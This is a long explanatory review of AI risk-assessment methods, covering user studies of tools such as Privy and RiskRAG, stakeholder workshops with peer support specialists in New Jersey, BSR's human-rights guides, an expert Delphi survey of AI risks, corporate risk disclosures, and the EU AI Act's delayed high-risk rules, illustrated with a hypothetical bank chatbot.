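Most people in each group preferred RiskRAG's report (58 per cent of developers, 63 per cent of designers and 70 per cent of media professionals). The share of developers, about 22 out of 38, was well below the 74 per cent in the earlier study. Some people who preferred the ordinary cards were used to the full text or found it easier to interpret than RiskRAG's chart. A bank might reasonably give its managers the chart and its engineers both the chart and the full text.

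### Privy with and without a language model

Readers may prefer one report over another more for its layout than its content. *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated users' opinions of a tool from independent experts' opinions of the results. The tool, Privy, helps people who are not privacy specialists write a *privacy impact assessment*, a report on how a product could harm people's privacy and what to do about it.

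Privy users describe a product, its intended and unintended uses, what its AI can do and what data it needs. They then choose from 12 types of privacy risk, explain how each could arise in the product, and plan mitigations. Privy has two versions with the same steps. One is a form in a Google Doc. The other uses GPT-4.1 to suggest uses and to write an example of each type of risk for the product. For mitigations, it only provides questions, such as how the product's users could limit or delete the data collected about them.

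The team recruited 24 people who worked on AI products and assigned 12 to each version. Each participant assessed a fictional product, either a meeting assistant that writes summaries or a social media feature that picks the audience for a post. They had 25 minutes to identify three risks and 15 minutes to plan mitigations. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each participant had used. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with 3 meaning "slightly disagree" and 4 meaning "slightly agree".

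| What the experts rated | With the language model | Form only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is tailored to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

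The language model improved every rating by about a point or more, and all the differences were statistically significant. With the form alone, people found risks that the experts considered relevant, but the ratings of their mitigation plans fell between "slightly disagree" and "slightly agree". A form will therefore probably help a bank's product teams more with finding risks than with planning mitigations.

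Users rated the two versions about equally. On a standard usability scale that runs to 100, the version with the language model scored 76.04 and the form scored 75.63. Ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly either. Each person tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with, and groups of 12 are too small to reveal modest differences. Even so, users' satisfaction was a poor indicator of the quality that experts saw. Users also rated their own work more favorably than the experts did. They rated their plans effective against 56 of the 72 risks, while the experts' average rating for effectiveness, across both versions, was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree".

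This casts some doubt on every result that rests on users' opinions, including the finding that 74 per cent of developers preferred RiskRAG's reports. Those reports may be better, but the developers' preference alone does not show that they are.

Both groups in the Privy study used Privy, so the study does not show how well people would have done without it. Participants could also paste the model's suggestions into their reports unchanged, so the experts' ratings measure what a person and the model produced together. One participant warned that less experienced colleagues might accept whatever the model wrote. Unlike the Farsight study, the Privy study did not include a later test without the tool. This may not matter much if the bank only wants good reports, but it matters more if the bank wants its staff to notice a new risk without the tool when a product changes.

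Some participants took precautions against this. One wrote down their own ideas before looking at the model's and suggested that Privy require everyone to do the same.

### Usability and effectiveness

These studies are fairly typical of the field. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools. Madaio had also worked on Farsight. Most of the evaluations were small, took place in laboratory settings and tested *usability* (how easily the intended users can use a tool). Few tested *effectiveness* (whether using the tool causes the intended change).

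Tools such as RiskRAG and Privy are meant to make products safer. For that to happen, someone has to identify a risk and propose a mitigation, managers have to fund it, engineers have to build it, and it has to work when real customers use the product. The user studies measure only the first two steps, so a tool can do well in them without making a product safer.

A hypothetical example shows how much the later stages can matter. At a bank with no tool, staff name 50 per cent of the serious risks, managers act on 20 per cent of those named, and each action prevents 50 per cent of the harm from that risk. If the risks are equally harmful, the bank prevents 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of the total harm. A tool that helps staff name 80 per cent of the risks would increase this to 8 per cent. Without the tool, the bank would prevent 15 per cent if managers acted on 60 per cent of the risks staff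 already named.

Comments from Privy's participants suggest that the share of risks acted on may be low. One said that leaders decide whether to fix a privacy risk or release the feature anyway. Another expected a manager to reply that privacy was not the first priority unless somebody complained. A third thought that developers' reports would never reach the leadership because a developer would not want to get in trouble for missing something. These are opinions from a few interviews, but an experiment in which strangers assess an invented product cannot reveal this problem because it involves no managers.

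A tool could also make things worse. Berman and colleagues cite earlier research finding that companies can use impact assessments to serve their own interests. For example, a bank might file a well-written Privy report as proof of diligence and release the product unchanged. A better-written report would be more convincing to a regulator who did not check whether the bank had acted on it.

Usability studies are still worthwhile, because nobody benefits from a tool that people refuse to use, and testing a prototype for 90 minutes is far cheaper than following a product for a year. Berman and colleagues accept this but ask for tests of effectiveness as well. They draw a comparison with education, where the United States government's What Works Clearinghouse reviews evaluations of new curricula and teaching methods. They acknowledge that the effect of a responsible AI tool may be difficult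 to measure, because people disagree about how to measure goals such as fairness.

### Following an assessment into the product

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors from outside the team that builds and runs an AI system can evaluate it. The paper borrows the idea of *assurance* from accounting, where it covers both a company's records and the processes behind them. The assessors interview everyone from leaders to the people the system affects, and examine its data, models and test results. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, and the assessors use a rubric to compare the work with good practice. Their final report recommends improvements.

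The researchers tried the method on two real systems, a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable in different organisations and identifies problems specific to each system.

This test is more realistic than one on an invented meeting assistant, because the systems had real managers, engineers and users. An outside assessor may also report a problem more readily than the developer who missed it. But the researchers applied their own method, and two systems are too few to show how it would perform elsewhere. Neither was a public chatbot like the bank's. Finding a problem also does not reduce harm by itself, and Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes. They call for large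 studies that follow systems over time.

The bank could start small, with its own assessments. After six months, someone outside the product team would check whether the engineers had built each mitigation in a report, whether it was still switched on, and whether a sample of conversations contained fewer of the errors it was meant to prevent. For example, if the report on the public assistant had recommended fixed answers about payment dates, that person would compare the dates in a sample of chats with the payment records.

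Such a check would show whether assessments lead to changes, but not whether a particular tool caused them, since the team might have made the same changes without it. To test that, an organisation would have to randomly assign some product teams to use the tool, have the others use their usual form, and compare the products. Each product is a single data point, however many conversations it handles, so a bank with two assistants could not run the experiment alone, but a group of banks or a regulator might be able to.

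## Studies with the people a deployment affects

Most of the people who tested Farsight, RiskRAG and Privy make AI products, so they had to guess how a product might harm other people. A deployer can also ask the people its system will affect. They may know things that no incident report contains, such as whether a bus runs to the office that a chatbot recommends. They also disagree with one another, so the deployer has to decide whose objections should count.

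### Peer support in New Jersey

Peer-run organisations help people with mental health conditions or addictions. Their staff, called *peer specialists*, have lived through similar problems. They offer emotional support and help with housing, food and benefits, but they are not clinicians. For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) worked with one such organisation in New Jersey. It was exploring an LLM that would help its specialists recommend activities, local services and government benefits.

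The team recruited 16 peer specialists and 10 service users. None of the service users had used generative AI in peer support, and half had never used it anywhere, so they might have had little to say if asked about its risks in the abstract. The researchers therefore used *comicboards*, which are unfinished comic strips. An introductory comic explained what an LLM is, and three more sets showed what the system could do, what data it would need and how it would learn from feedback. For each of these sets, participants read a short scene about a specialist and a service user, then discussed possible benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks. Specialists and service users met separately so that they could speak freely. The sessions took place on Zoom, mostly in groups of two to five, and lasted about an hour.

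Participants expected real benefits, including less paperwork and plainer explanations of benefit rules. They also named risks and proposed mitigations for them.

| Risk | What could happen | What participants proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical language | The model writes of "patients" and "compliance", and people disengage | Experienced peer specialists write the prompts in the language of recovery |
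| Advice that ignores poverty | The model suggests a service that no bus reaches, or a call to somebody without a phone | Managers keep a local directory up to date, and staff record what each person has already tried |
| Damaged trust | A service user blames the specialist for the model's mistake | Specialists listen first, use the model between sessions, and correct errors together with the service user |
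| Exposure of private details | Immigration status, criminal records or medical history reach the wrong people | Separate consent for each type of data, short storage, narrow access, and initials or numbers for names |
| Harmful crisis response | The system calls the police to somebody in distress | A specialist asks about safety first, and a mobile crisis team responds |
| Loss of skill | Specialists repeat the model's suggestions and stop using their own experience | Specialists treat each suggestion as a guess, check it and reword it |

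One specialist had already seen a model fail at this kind of work. When asked about a housing authority, the model gave two wrong web addresses, a street address that did not seem to exist, and a phone number that did not work.

The other risks are mostly expectations, because nobody in the workshops used a working version of the system. The researchers also showed participants some risks and mitigations of their own, so that participants would not have to come up with the first ideas themselves. This probably made the discussion easier, but some answers may reflect those examples.

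### What the general categories miss

Risk taxonomies usually leave out the perspectives of different stakeholders, according to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026). Two risks from New Jersey show why this omission matters.

Advice that ignores poverty can be accurate and still fail the person who receives it. If a model recommends a food bank in the next town and gives the correct address and opening hours, the answer would pass a fact check, but somebody without a car or bus fare still goes hungry. One specialist gave the example of telling a person to sleep eight hours when they do not know where they will sleep that night. Like Tessa's diet tips, this is reasonable advice for most people but bad advice for the people who would receive it. "False or misleading information" is probably one of the nearest headings in the MIT repository,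 but nothing in the food bank answer is false. "Unequal performance across groups" comes closer, but a tester who had only that heading would not know to check for bus routes, phones and identity documents.

The nearest heading for damaged trust is "overreliance and unsafe use". The usual remedy for overreliance is to encourage users to doubt the system. The participants worried about overreliance, but they also feared that service users would stop trusting their peer specialists. Peer specialists have no clinical title, so their authority depends on their relationship with the service user. A service user may accept the model's advice only because a specialist introduced it, and may then blame the specialist if the advice is wrong. A notice that AI makes mistakes would do little to repair that relationship. The participants proposed admitting the error and working out a correction together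 because that might repair it.

### Simulated stakeholders

Workshops take time, so some researchers use a language model to simulate what stakeholders would say. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) does this for three invented systems: one that decides whether a patient needs surgery, one that drives a car and one that blocks suspicious bank transactions.

For each system, GPT-4o listed nine kinds of stakeholder, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers named each one in a short description, such as "surgeons using" the system or the system "that impacts" patients, and had a model reword the description in six ways. IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus then listed risks for every version. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if it appeared in all the versions that had produced any risks. If a risk counted for one stakeholder but not for another, the researchers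 recorded a conflict.

| System | Stakeholders | Risks | Risks with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

The fraud case has eight stakeholders because the tool found no risks at all for the ninth.

Another program wrote a rule to explain each judgement, with an "if" part for the reasons and a "despite" part for the considerations against it. These rules can show where two stakeholders use the same fact in opposite ways. For example, one might see no risk if a human reviews every decision, while the other sees a risk despite the review. A bank that found this disagreement could plan a meeting to discuss human review.

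The conflict rates are much less useful, because one dissenter among nine is enough to create a conflict, and the dissent may come from the wording. Suppose the tool recognised a risk in 90 per cent of descriptions, whichever stakeholder they named. If the results were independent, it would recognise the risk in all six versions for only about 53 per cent of stakeholders, so nine stakeholders would almost always "disagree" even if their views were the same. The measured rates are lower, but Yadav and colleagues do not report how often a stakeholder would conflict with itself on a second set of rewordings, so some of the conflicts may be noise.

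Nobody compared the simulated views with those of real surgeons, patients or bank customers either. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations. Wang and Morgenstern (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, provide evidence that the gap is serious. In their studies of four models, with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities, the models could misrepresent these groups and make their members seem more alike than they are. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful that models can contribute to debates about fairness, because they have learned from so many points of view, but warns that one moderate answer can hide several groups with incompatible values. Participants in New Jersey had noticed that models tend to use clinical language,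 so a simulated service user might well use a psychiatrist's vocabulary.

Even a perfect simulation of service users could not replace consulting them, because a model's prediction that someone would agree is not their consent. A service user can refuse to let the organisation store their medical history, and can complain later if it does so anyway.

Simulation can still help people prepare for a discussion. Zhou and colleagues used simulated stakeholders to produce a list of risks for a companion chatbot. They then recruited 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, in 11 teams. Some teams started from the simulated list and others from a list written by AI practitioners. Those who started from the simulated list named more risks, especially systemic ones. The researchers present their tool as a complement to participation by real users.

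### Severity and responsibility in BSR's guides

Once people have named their concerns, the deployer has to decide which to address first and what it owes to whom. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) offers a method based on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. BSR, short for Business for Social Responsibility, advises large companies. Its method judges severity by the effect on people, not on the company, using three criteria:

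- *Scope*: how many people the harm affects
- *Scale*: how serious it is for each of them
- *Remediability*: whether a remedy could put them back in the position they were in before

Likelihood is a fourth criterion, and each criterion has five levels. Rating remediability separately shows differences that a single severity score can hide. If a bank's chatbot causes 10,000 customers to pay a £12 late fee, the bank can refund them all. A peer support tool that reveals one person's immigration status to the authorities causes a harm of much smaller scope, but a refund can't undo a deportation. BSR also asks assessors to pay special attention to vulnerable groups, including "hidden" groups whose members may not speak up because they need to stay out of sight.

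The likelihood levels need adapting to a chatbot. The lowest covers any chance up to 10 per cent, and the highest starts at 90 per cent. If the bank's assistant gives 100 wrong dates in 20,000 answers a month, the likelihood of a wrong date is at the lowest level for each answer but at the highest for each month. BSR expects assessors to adjust the ranges to the product, so the bank should choose a unit, such as an answer or a month, before it rates anything.

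A company's duty then depends on its connection to the harm, as BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) explains.

| Connection | Meaning | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent it, and provide a remedy |
| Contributes to it | It enables or encourages somebody else to cause the harm | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and provide a remedy |
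| Is linked to it | Its only involvement is through a product, service or business relationship | Use its leverage |

*Leverage* is the ability to influence whoever is causing the harm, for example through a contract. The bank can probably negotiate terms with its vendor, while a small charity may have to accept the standard ones. BSR says a company without leverage should try to gain some. Charities could do this by negotiating as a group.

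A company may also move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it knew, or should have known, about the harm and did nothing. A workshop therefore affects an organisation's responsibility as well as its knowledge, because once a specialist has warned it about automatic police calls, it can no longer claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

BSR also rejects two common ideas in risk management. One is *risk tolerance*, in which a company decides to accept some risk and does little or nothing about it. The other is *offsetting*, in which benefits cancel out harms. In the earlier retrieval example, the total harm fell but customers' privacy got worse, and BSR would not let the more accurate dates excuse the leaks. BSR concedes that perfect mitigation is impossible and that companies may have to deal with the most severe harms first. Some risk will therefore remain after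 launch even under BSR's approach, but the company must keep trying to reduce it and, in many cases, must compensate the people it harms.

### A conflict over calling the police

A mitigation that protects one group can harm another. In such cases, BSR recommends *counterbalancing*, a set of five questions modelled on how human rights courts reason. In BSR's example, a chatbot's developer considers blocking all questions about elections, because wrong answers could mislead voters. The block would also keep people from learning where to vote. The five questions lead the developer towards narrower options, such as answering basic factual questions or tightening the limits only near an election.

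In the peer support study, a specialist said that some chat systems call the police automatically because their operators fear liability, and that this can endanger the person asking for help. Calling the police might save somebody in immediate danger, but it might also traumatise somebody who wanted to talk, especially in a community with bad experiences of the police.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool flags 50 conversations a month, and that five of these people are in immediate danger. The five questions would apply as follows:

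- *Principle.* Can people still seek help safely in some other way? They can talk to a specialist without the tool, but only if they know in advance what the tool might do.
- *Legitimacy.* Saving lives is a legitimate aim. Protecting the organisation from a lawsuit is a much weaker reason to send police to somebody's home.
- *Necessity.* Participants described an alternative, in which a specialist first asks whether the person is safe. Some areas also have mobile crisis teams made up of a peer, a clinician and a psychiatrist. Where these are available, an automatic call to the police is hard to justify.
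- *Proportionality.* The least intrusive version alerts a specialist on duty, then the crisis team, and calls the police only if the danger is immediate and nobody else can arrive in time.
- *Nondiscrimination.* The organisation should check whether the tool flags some groups wrongly more often, for instance people who describe distress in another language or in metaphors.

If the specialist takes ten minutes and judges every case correctly, 45 people avoid an unnecessary police visit and five wait ten minutes longer for help. If the specialist misjudges one of the five, that person may get no help at all. The organisation also needs somebody on duty whenever the tool is running, so it might have to switch the tool off at night.

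The alternative looks better if the organisation can staff it, but the five questions don't determine how many unwanted police visits it would have to prevent to justify a ten-minute delay. Service users' relatives did not take part in the study, and some might prefer the automatic call. If relevance is partly a value judgement, as LITMUS argues, so is the choice of a mitigation. BSR suggests consulting stakeholders when several options pass the test. Here, they should include relatives and people who have experienced a police response.

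Other conflicts are easier to settle because each person can choose for themselves. One specialist liked that a model could build on earlier conversations, while a service user was comfortable only with short-term storage and thought more than a year was too long. The specialist suggested offering one version with memory and one without, and explaining that the version without memory would be less helpful.

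### Objections to participation

*Small samples.* Twenty-six people from one organisation cannot represent everyone who uses peer support. Peng and colleagues say they kept recruiting until their analysis produced no new themes, a point called *saturation*. This is a reasonable standard for discovering risks, because one person who knows about a risk is enough to reveal it. It is not a basis for ranking risks, which a large survey of experts might provide. It can also miss rare problems. If one service user in ten has a particular concern, a random group of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of including nobody who shares it. The bank should therefore consider a risk worth investigating even if only one participant describes it, and should not take participants' silence about a risk as evidence of safety.

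*Cost.* The New Jersey participants each received a $60 gift card, for a total of $1,560, and the recordings last a little over ten hours. Preparing the comics and analysing the transcripts surely cost much more. BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) acknowledges that companies release products too quickly to consult people about each one, and that well-known civil society groups already receive more requests than they can handle. It recommends a standing advisory group for general questions, occasional consultations on particular issues, and detailed work only on high-risk products. The bank could hold a workshop with customers in arrears before launching its public assistant, and skip the workshop when it only changes the greeting.

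*Unrepresentative voices.* The people who join a workshop may differ from those most at risk. In New Jersey, specialists recruited service users through their own networks, which may have favoured people who got on well with them. The sessions took place on Zoom, although specialists mentioned members who would not use a mobile phone or struggled to open an email account. The Alan Turing Institute warns that vulnerable people may lack the capacity to take part. Comicboards remove the need for technical knowledge, and payment lowers another barrier. Where direct contact is impossible, BSR accepts independent experts or civil society organisations as substitutes. A debt charity could tell the bank a lot about customers too ashamed to attend, but it would draw on its own clients' experience and might not know about people who never ask for help.

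BSR notes that in ordinary stakeholder engagement, one party, typically the company, keeps most or all of the decision-making power. The peer support organisation had committed to exploring LLMs before the workshops began, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that earlier sessions might have raised the question of whether to use one at all. Some harms also cannot be removed by discussion. Partnership on AI's *Purpose of the Guidelines* gives the example of the environmental damage from running large AI systems.

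BSR's main reply is that companies should tell participants which suggestions they adopted, which they rejected and why. This makes it harder to ignore participants without their knowledge, but a company can still reject any suggestion as long as it gives a reason. A stronger remedy is to give the people affected control over particular decisions. The peer support organisation could let a committee with a majority of service users set the storage limit and the rules for calling the police, and agree in advance not to launch the tool until the committee has approved both.

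## What experts prioritise and what companies disclose

To rank its risks, the bank could look at a large survey of experts and read other companies' reports to see how they deal with the same risks. Two linked studies from 2026 cover both kinds of evidence, using the 24 risks in the MIT repository. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies and reviewed their designs but did not influence the data or analysis.

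### How the Delphi study worked

In a *Delphi study*, a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds. After each one, the members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may change their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior member to sway the rest, and repetition helps separate real disagreement from confusion about a definition.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

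For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments add no new mitigations specific to AI. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

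| Risk | Mean severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none fell below 5 per cent.

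The order of the top five risks means little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. For that question, all the experts chose from all 24 risks, including those outside their own fields.

### What a deployer can learn from the ratings

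Expert opinion is a reasonable way to set rough priorities for risks that have no track record, but the panel's percentages are estimates, not measured frequencies. The experts specialise in AI risk, not forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to join such a panel. The experts finished rating in November 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

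The percentages also can't be combined into one overall forecast. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this figure and warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

The severity scale suits governments better than a single deployer. In the earlier bank example, harmful answers about loans cost customers between £2,000 and £14,000 a month, depending on how well the filter worked. On the panel's scale, a financial loss below $10,000 is negligible and a loss of up to $1 million is minor. Both of the bank's estimates therefore fall in the lowest two levels, although the difference between them could decide whether the bank launches its assistant.

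The two scenarios also don't provide a value for *e*, the share of harm that a mitigation prevents. The experts received only a brief description of "pragmatic mitigations", so each may have imagined different measures. This makes it hard to interpret the fall in the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 to 12 per cent, which would imply an *e* of about 0.44. The researchers did not ask which mitigations would work or what they would cost.

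### Vulnerability and responsibility

For nearly every risk, the experts rated users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable but at most moderately responsible for addressing it. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of the 14 sectors, they rated information (which includes software and telecommunications), national security and finance as the most vulnerable. They were especially concerned about fraud and security weaknesses in finance, and about privacy, discrimination and overreliance in health care.

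Better evidence could in principle settle experts' disagreements about vulnerability, which mostly depends on who is exposed to what. Disagreement about responsibility is harder to settle because it concerns who *should* act. The score for responsibility also combines an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A bank that rents a model may have a strong duty to prevent biased answers but no ability to retrain the model, and a single score doesn't show that difference.

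*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the companion study of large companies, illustrates how responsibility is divided between a model's developer and the organisations that use it. In its example, a hospital uses a vision model to diagnose skin cancer, and a retailer uses the same model to process returned stock. Each organisation controls how it uses the model, but not how the developer trained it. The last two rows of the table extend the example with measures that each organisation might take.

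| | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | The model is less accurate for patients with darker skin | Fraudsters exploit weaknesses in how the model reads images |
| Risk category | Unequal performance | AI security vulnerabilities |
| What the developer could do | Train on more images of darker skin and publish accuracy by skin tone | Make the model harder to fool and warn customers about known attacks |
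| What the deployer could do | Test the model on its own patients and have a dermatologist check the results | Limit automatic refunds and have staff inspect expensive returns |

The developer may not know that a retailer is paying refunds based on its model's output, so it can't be expected to set the refund limit. The hospital can't correct the training images, but it can refuse to use the model for patients on whom it performs badly. Developers and deployers need information from each other, so a deployer has good reason to ask for test results in its contract.

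### What large companies acknowledge

For the companion study, Saeri and colleagues examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, mostly in early 2026, including an annual report from every company. A language model searched the relevant passages for the 24 risks, and a human reviewer decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

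Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers also drew a random sample from the next 900 and counted each sampled company nine times to represent that group. They estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70 per cent.

These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Two people independently judged whether a passage acknowledged any risk, and their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied.

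Companies tended not to acknowledge the risks that the Delphi panel considered most severe. None of the 100 largest mentioned power centralisation or competitive dynamics, and four mentioned dangerous capabilities. Across the risks, severity and acknowledgement were essentially uncorrelated. This is not very surprising, because the panel rated harm to the whole world, while annual reports are mainly for investors. A supermarket that uses AI to plan deliveries has little reason to tell its shareholders about a race between AI developers. It is more worrying that companies say so little about risks in their own deployments.

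### Acknowledgement by sector and role

The next table covers seven risks that could matter to the bank. The responsibility scores are the Delphi panel's average ratings for deployers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column includes only companies in sectors that the panel rated extremely vulnerable to that risk.

| Risk | Deployers' responsibility | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it | Those in extremely vulnerable sectors |
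|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 4.3 | 41% | 59% |
| Fraud and scams | 4.1 | 29% | 49% |
| Loss of privacy | 4.3 | 26% | 41% |
| False information | 4.0 | 16% | 31% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4.1 | 6% | 13% |
| Unequal performance | 4.3 | 4% | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 4.7 | 1% | 3% |

Companies did pay some attention to their sector's risks. For each extra point of vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. Even so, when a sector was extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in it failed to acknowledge the risk 77 per cent of the time. The 21 financial companies in the largest 100 acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks each, compared with 7.1 for information companies.

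Saeri and colleagues found no such pattern for responsibility. Deployers scored highest for multi-agent risks, which only one of the largest 100 companies acknowledged. However, 96 of those companies deploy AI, so the figures for deployers are almost the same as those for all 100.

Among the 13 developers of general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged *misalignment*, in which an AI acts against human goals or values. This comparison is probably unfair to the developers, because the researchers excluded model cards and other documents about single models, where developers often discuss misalignment. They also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, because neither was a listed company when they drew the sample.

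### Disclosure and practice

Saeri and colleagues treat disclosure as an imperfect sign of what companies do, and think they have probably underestimated companies' risk management. A bank could test its chatbot every week but publish nothing about it, perhaps to keep an advantage over its competitors, and the study would not count it as acknowledging a risk. The study would count a bank that published a page of principles mentioning a risk, even if that bank never tested anything. The figure of 32 per cent therefore does not show that a third of the largest companies ignore AI risks.

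The study does show how little an outsider can learn from company disclosures. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any risk. The researchers had planned to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail.

Without that match, a reader can't judge whether a mitigation is suitable. For example, "a human in the loop" could mean any of the nine roles that Khlaaf lists. The bank therefore can't confidently copy mitigations from its competitors' annual reports.

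### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The law may require companies to keep better records. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, sets out four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. High-risk uses include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, software that sorts job applications, and exam scoring.

Under the Act, whether a system belongs on this list depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, not on the model inside it. The bank's public assistant is not high-risk if it only explains how loans work, but the same model would be if the bank used it to score applicants. The coding assistant could become high-risk if managers used its records to decide which engineers to promote, because the list covers the management of workers.

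A change of purpose can also change the bank's legal role. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use, and that it can also take them on by substantially modifying the system.

Intended purpose is harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a tool that does one thing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that what such a system can do depends on its prompts, tools and surroundings, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. For example, a customer might tell a bank's assistant their income and ask whether they would get a mortgage. If the assistant says no, the customer may never apply. The bank did not intend to score anyone's credit, but the effect on that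 customer is much the same as if it had. The bank should therefore test how the assistant responds to such questions, as well as document its intended purpose.

### Duties on deployers and the delay

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure it suits the system's purpose. Article 27 of the original 2024 text requires some deployers, including those that score people's credit, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

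Providers have more to do, but the law leaves many of the details to them. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. They found that 27 of these, or 31 per cent, directly address something that can go wrong with AI, such as unrepresentative data or people trusting an output too readily. Another 40 concern processes and 20 documents. The 31 per cent is approximate because the four people who classified the requirements work at the same institution and agreed least about which ones address AI-specific risks.

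All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, concern processes. A provider must identify the foreseeable risks of its system, but the article does not list them. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system would have to decide which risks are relevant, perhaps using a risk catalogue.

These high-risk rules are also not yet in force. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

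One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are meant to turn general demands, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, into requirements a company can test. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

Until December 2027, then, the Act will not require even the provider of a credit-scoring system to judge its residual risk acceptable. That date may make no difference to the bank's public assistant, because the assistant is not high-risk. The Act's transparency rules were not delayed. They have covered chatbots that talk to the public since August 2026, so customers should know they are talking to a machine.

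### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima framework

Two voluntary schemes ask companies to explain how they manage AI. One is *ISO/IEC 42001*, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It includes a catalogue of controls, which are measures an organisation can take to manage its risks. As Saeri and colleagues explain, an organisation that follows the standard must list every control and justify in writing why it included or excluded each one.

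This makes omissions visible. If the bank decided not to give customers a way to report wrong answers, it would have to write down why, and an auditor could question the reason. But the bank could justify a control without showing that it works. It could include a disclaimer, for instance, despite the lack of evidence that disclaimers affect users. Ziosi and colleagues add that standards such as this one mainly address AI built for narrow tasks. The bank's two assistants also need different controls, so a single list for the whole company could hide a gap in either one.

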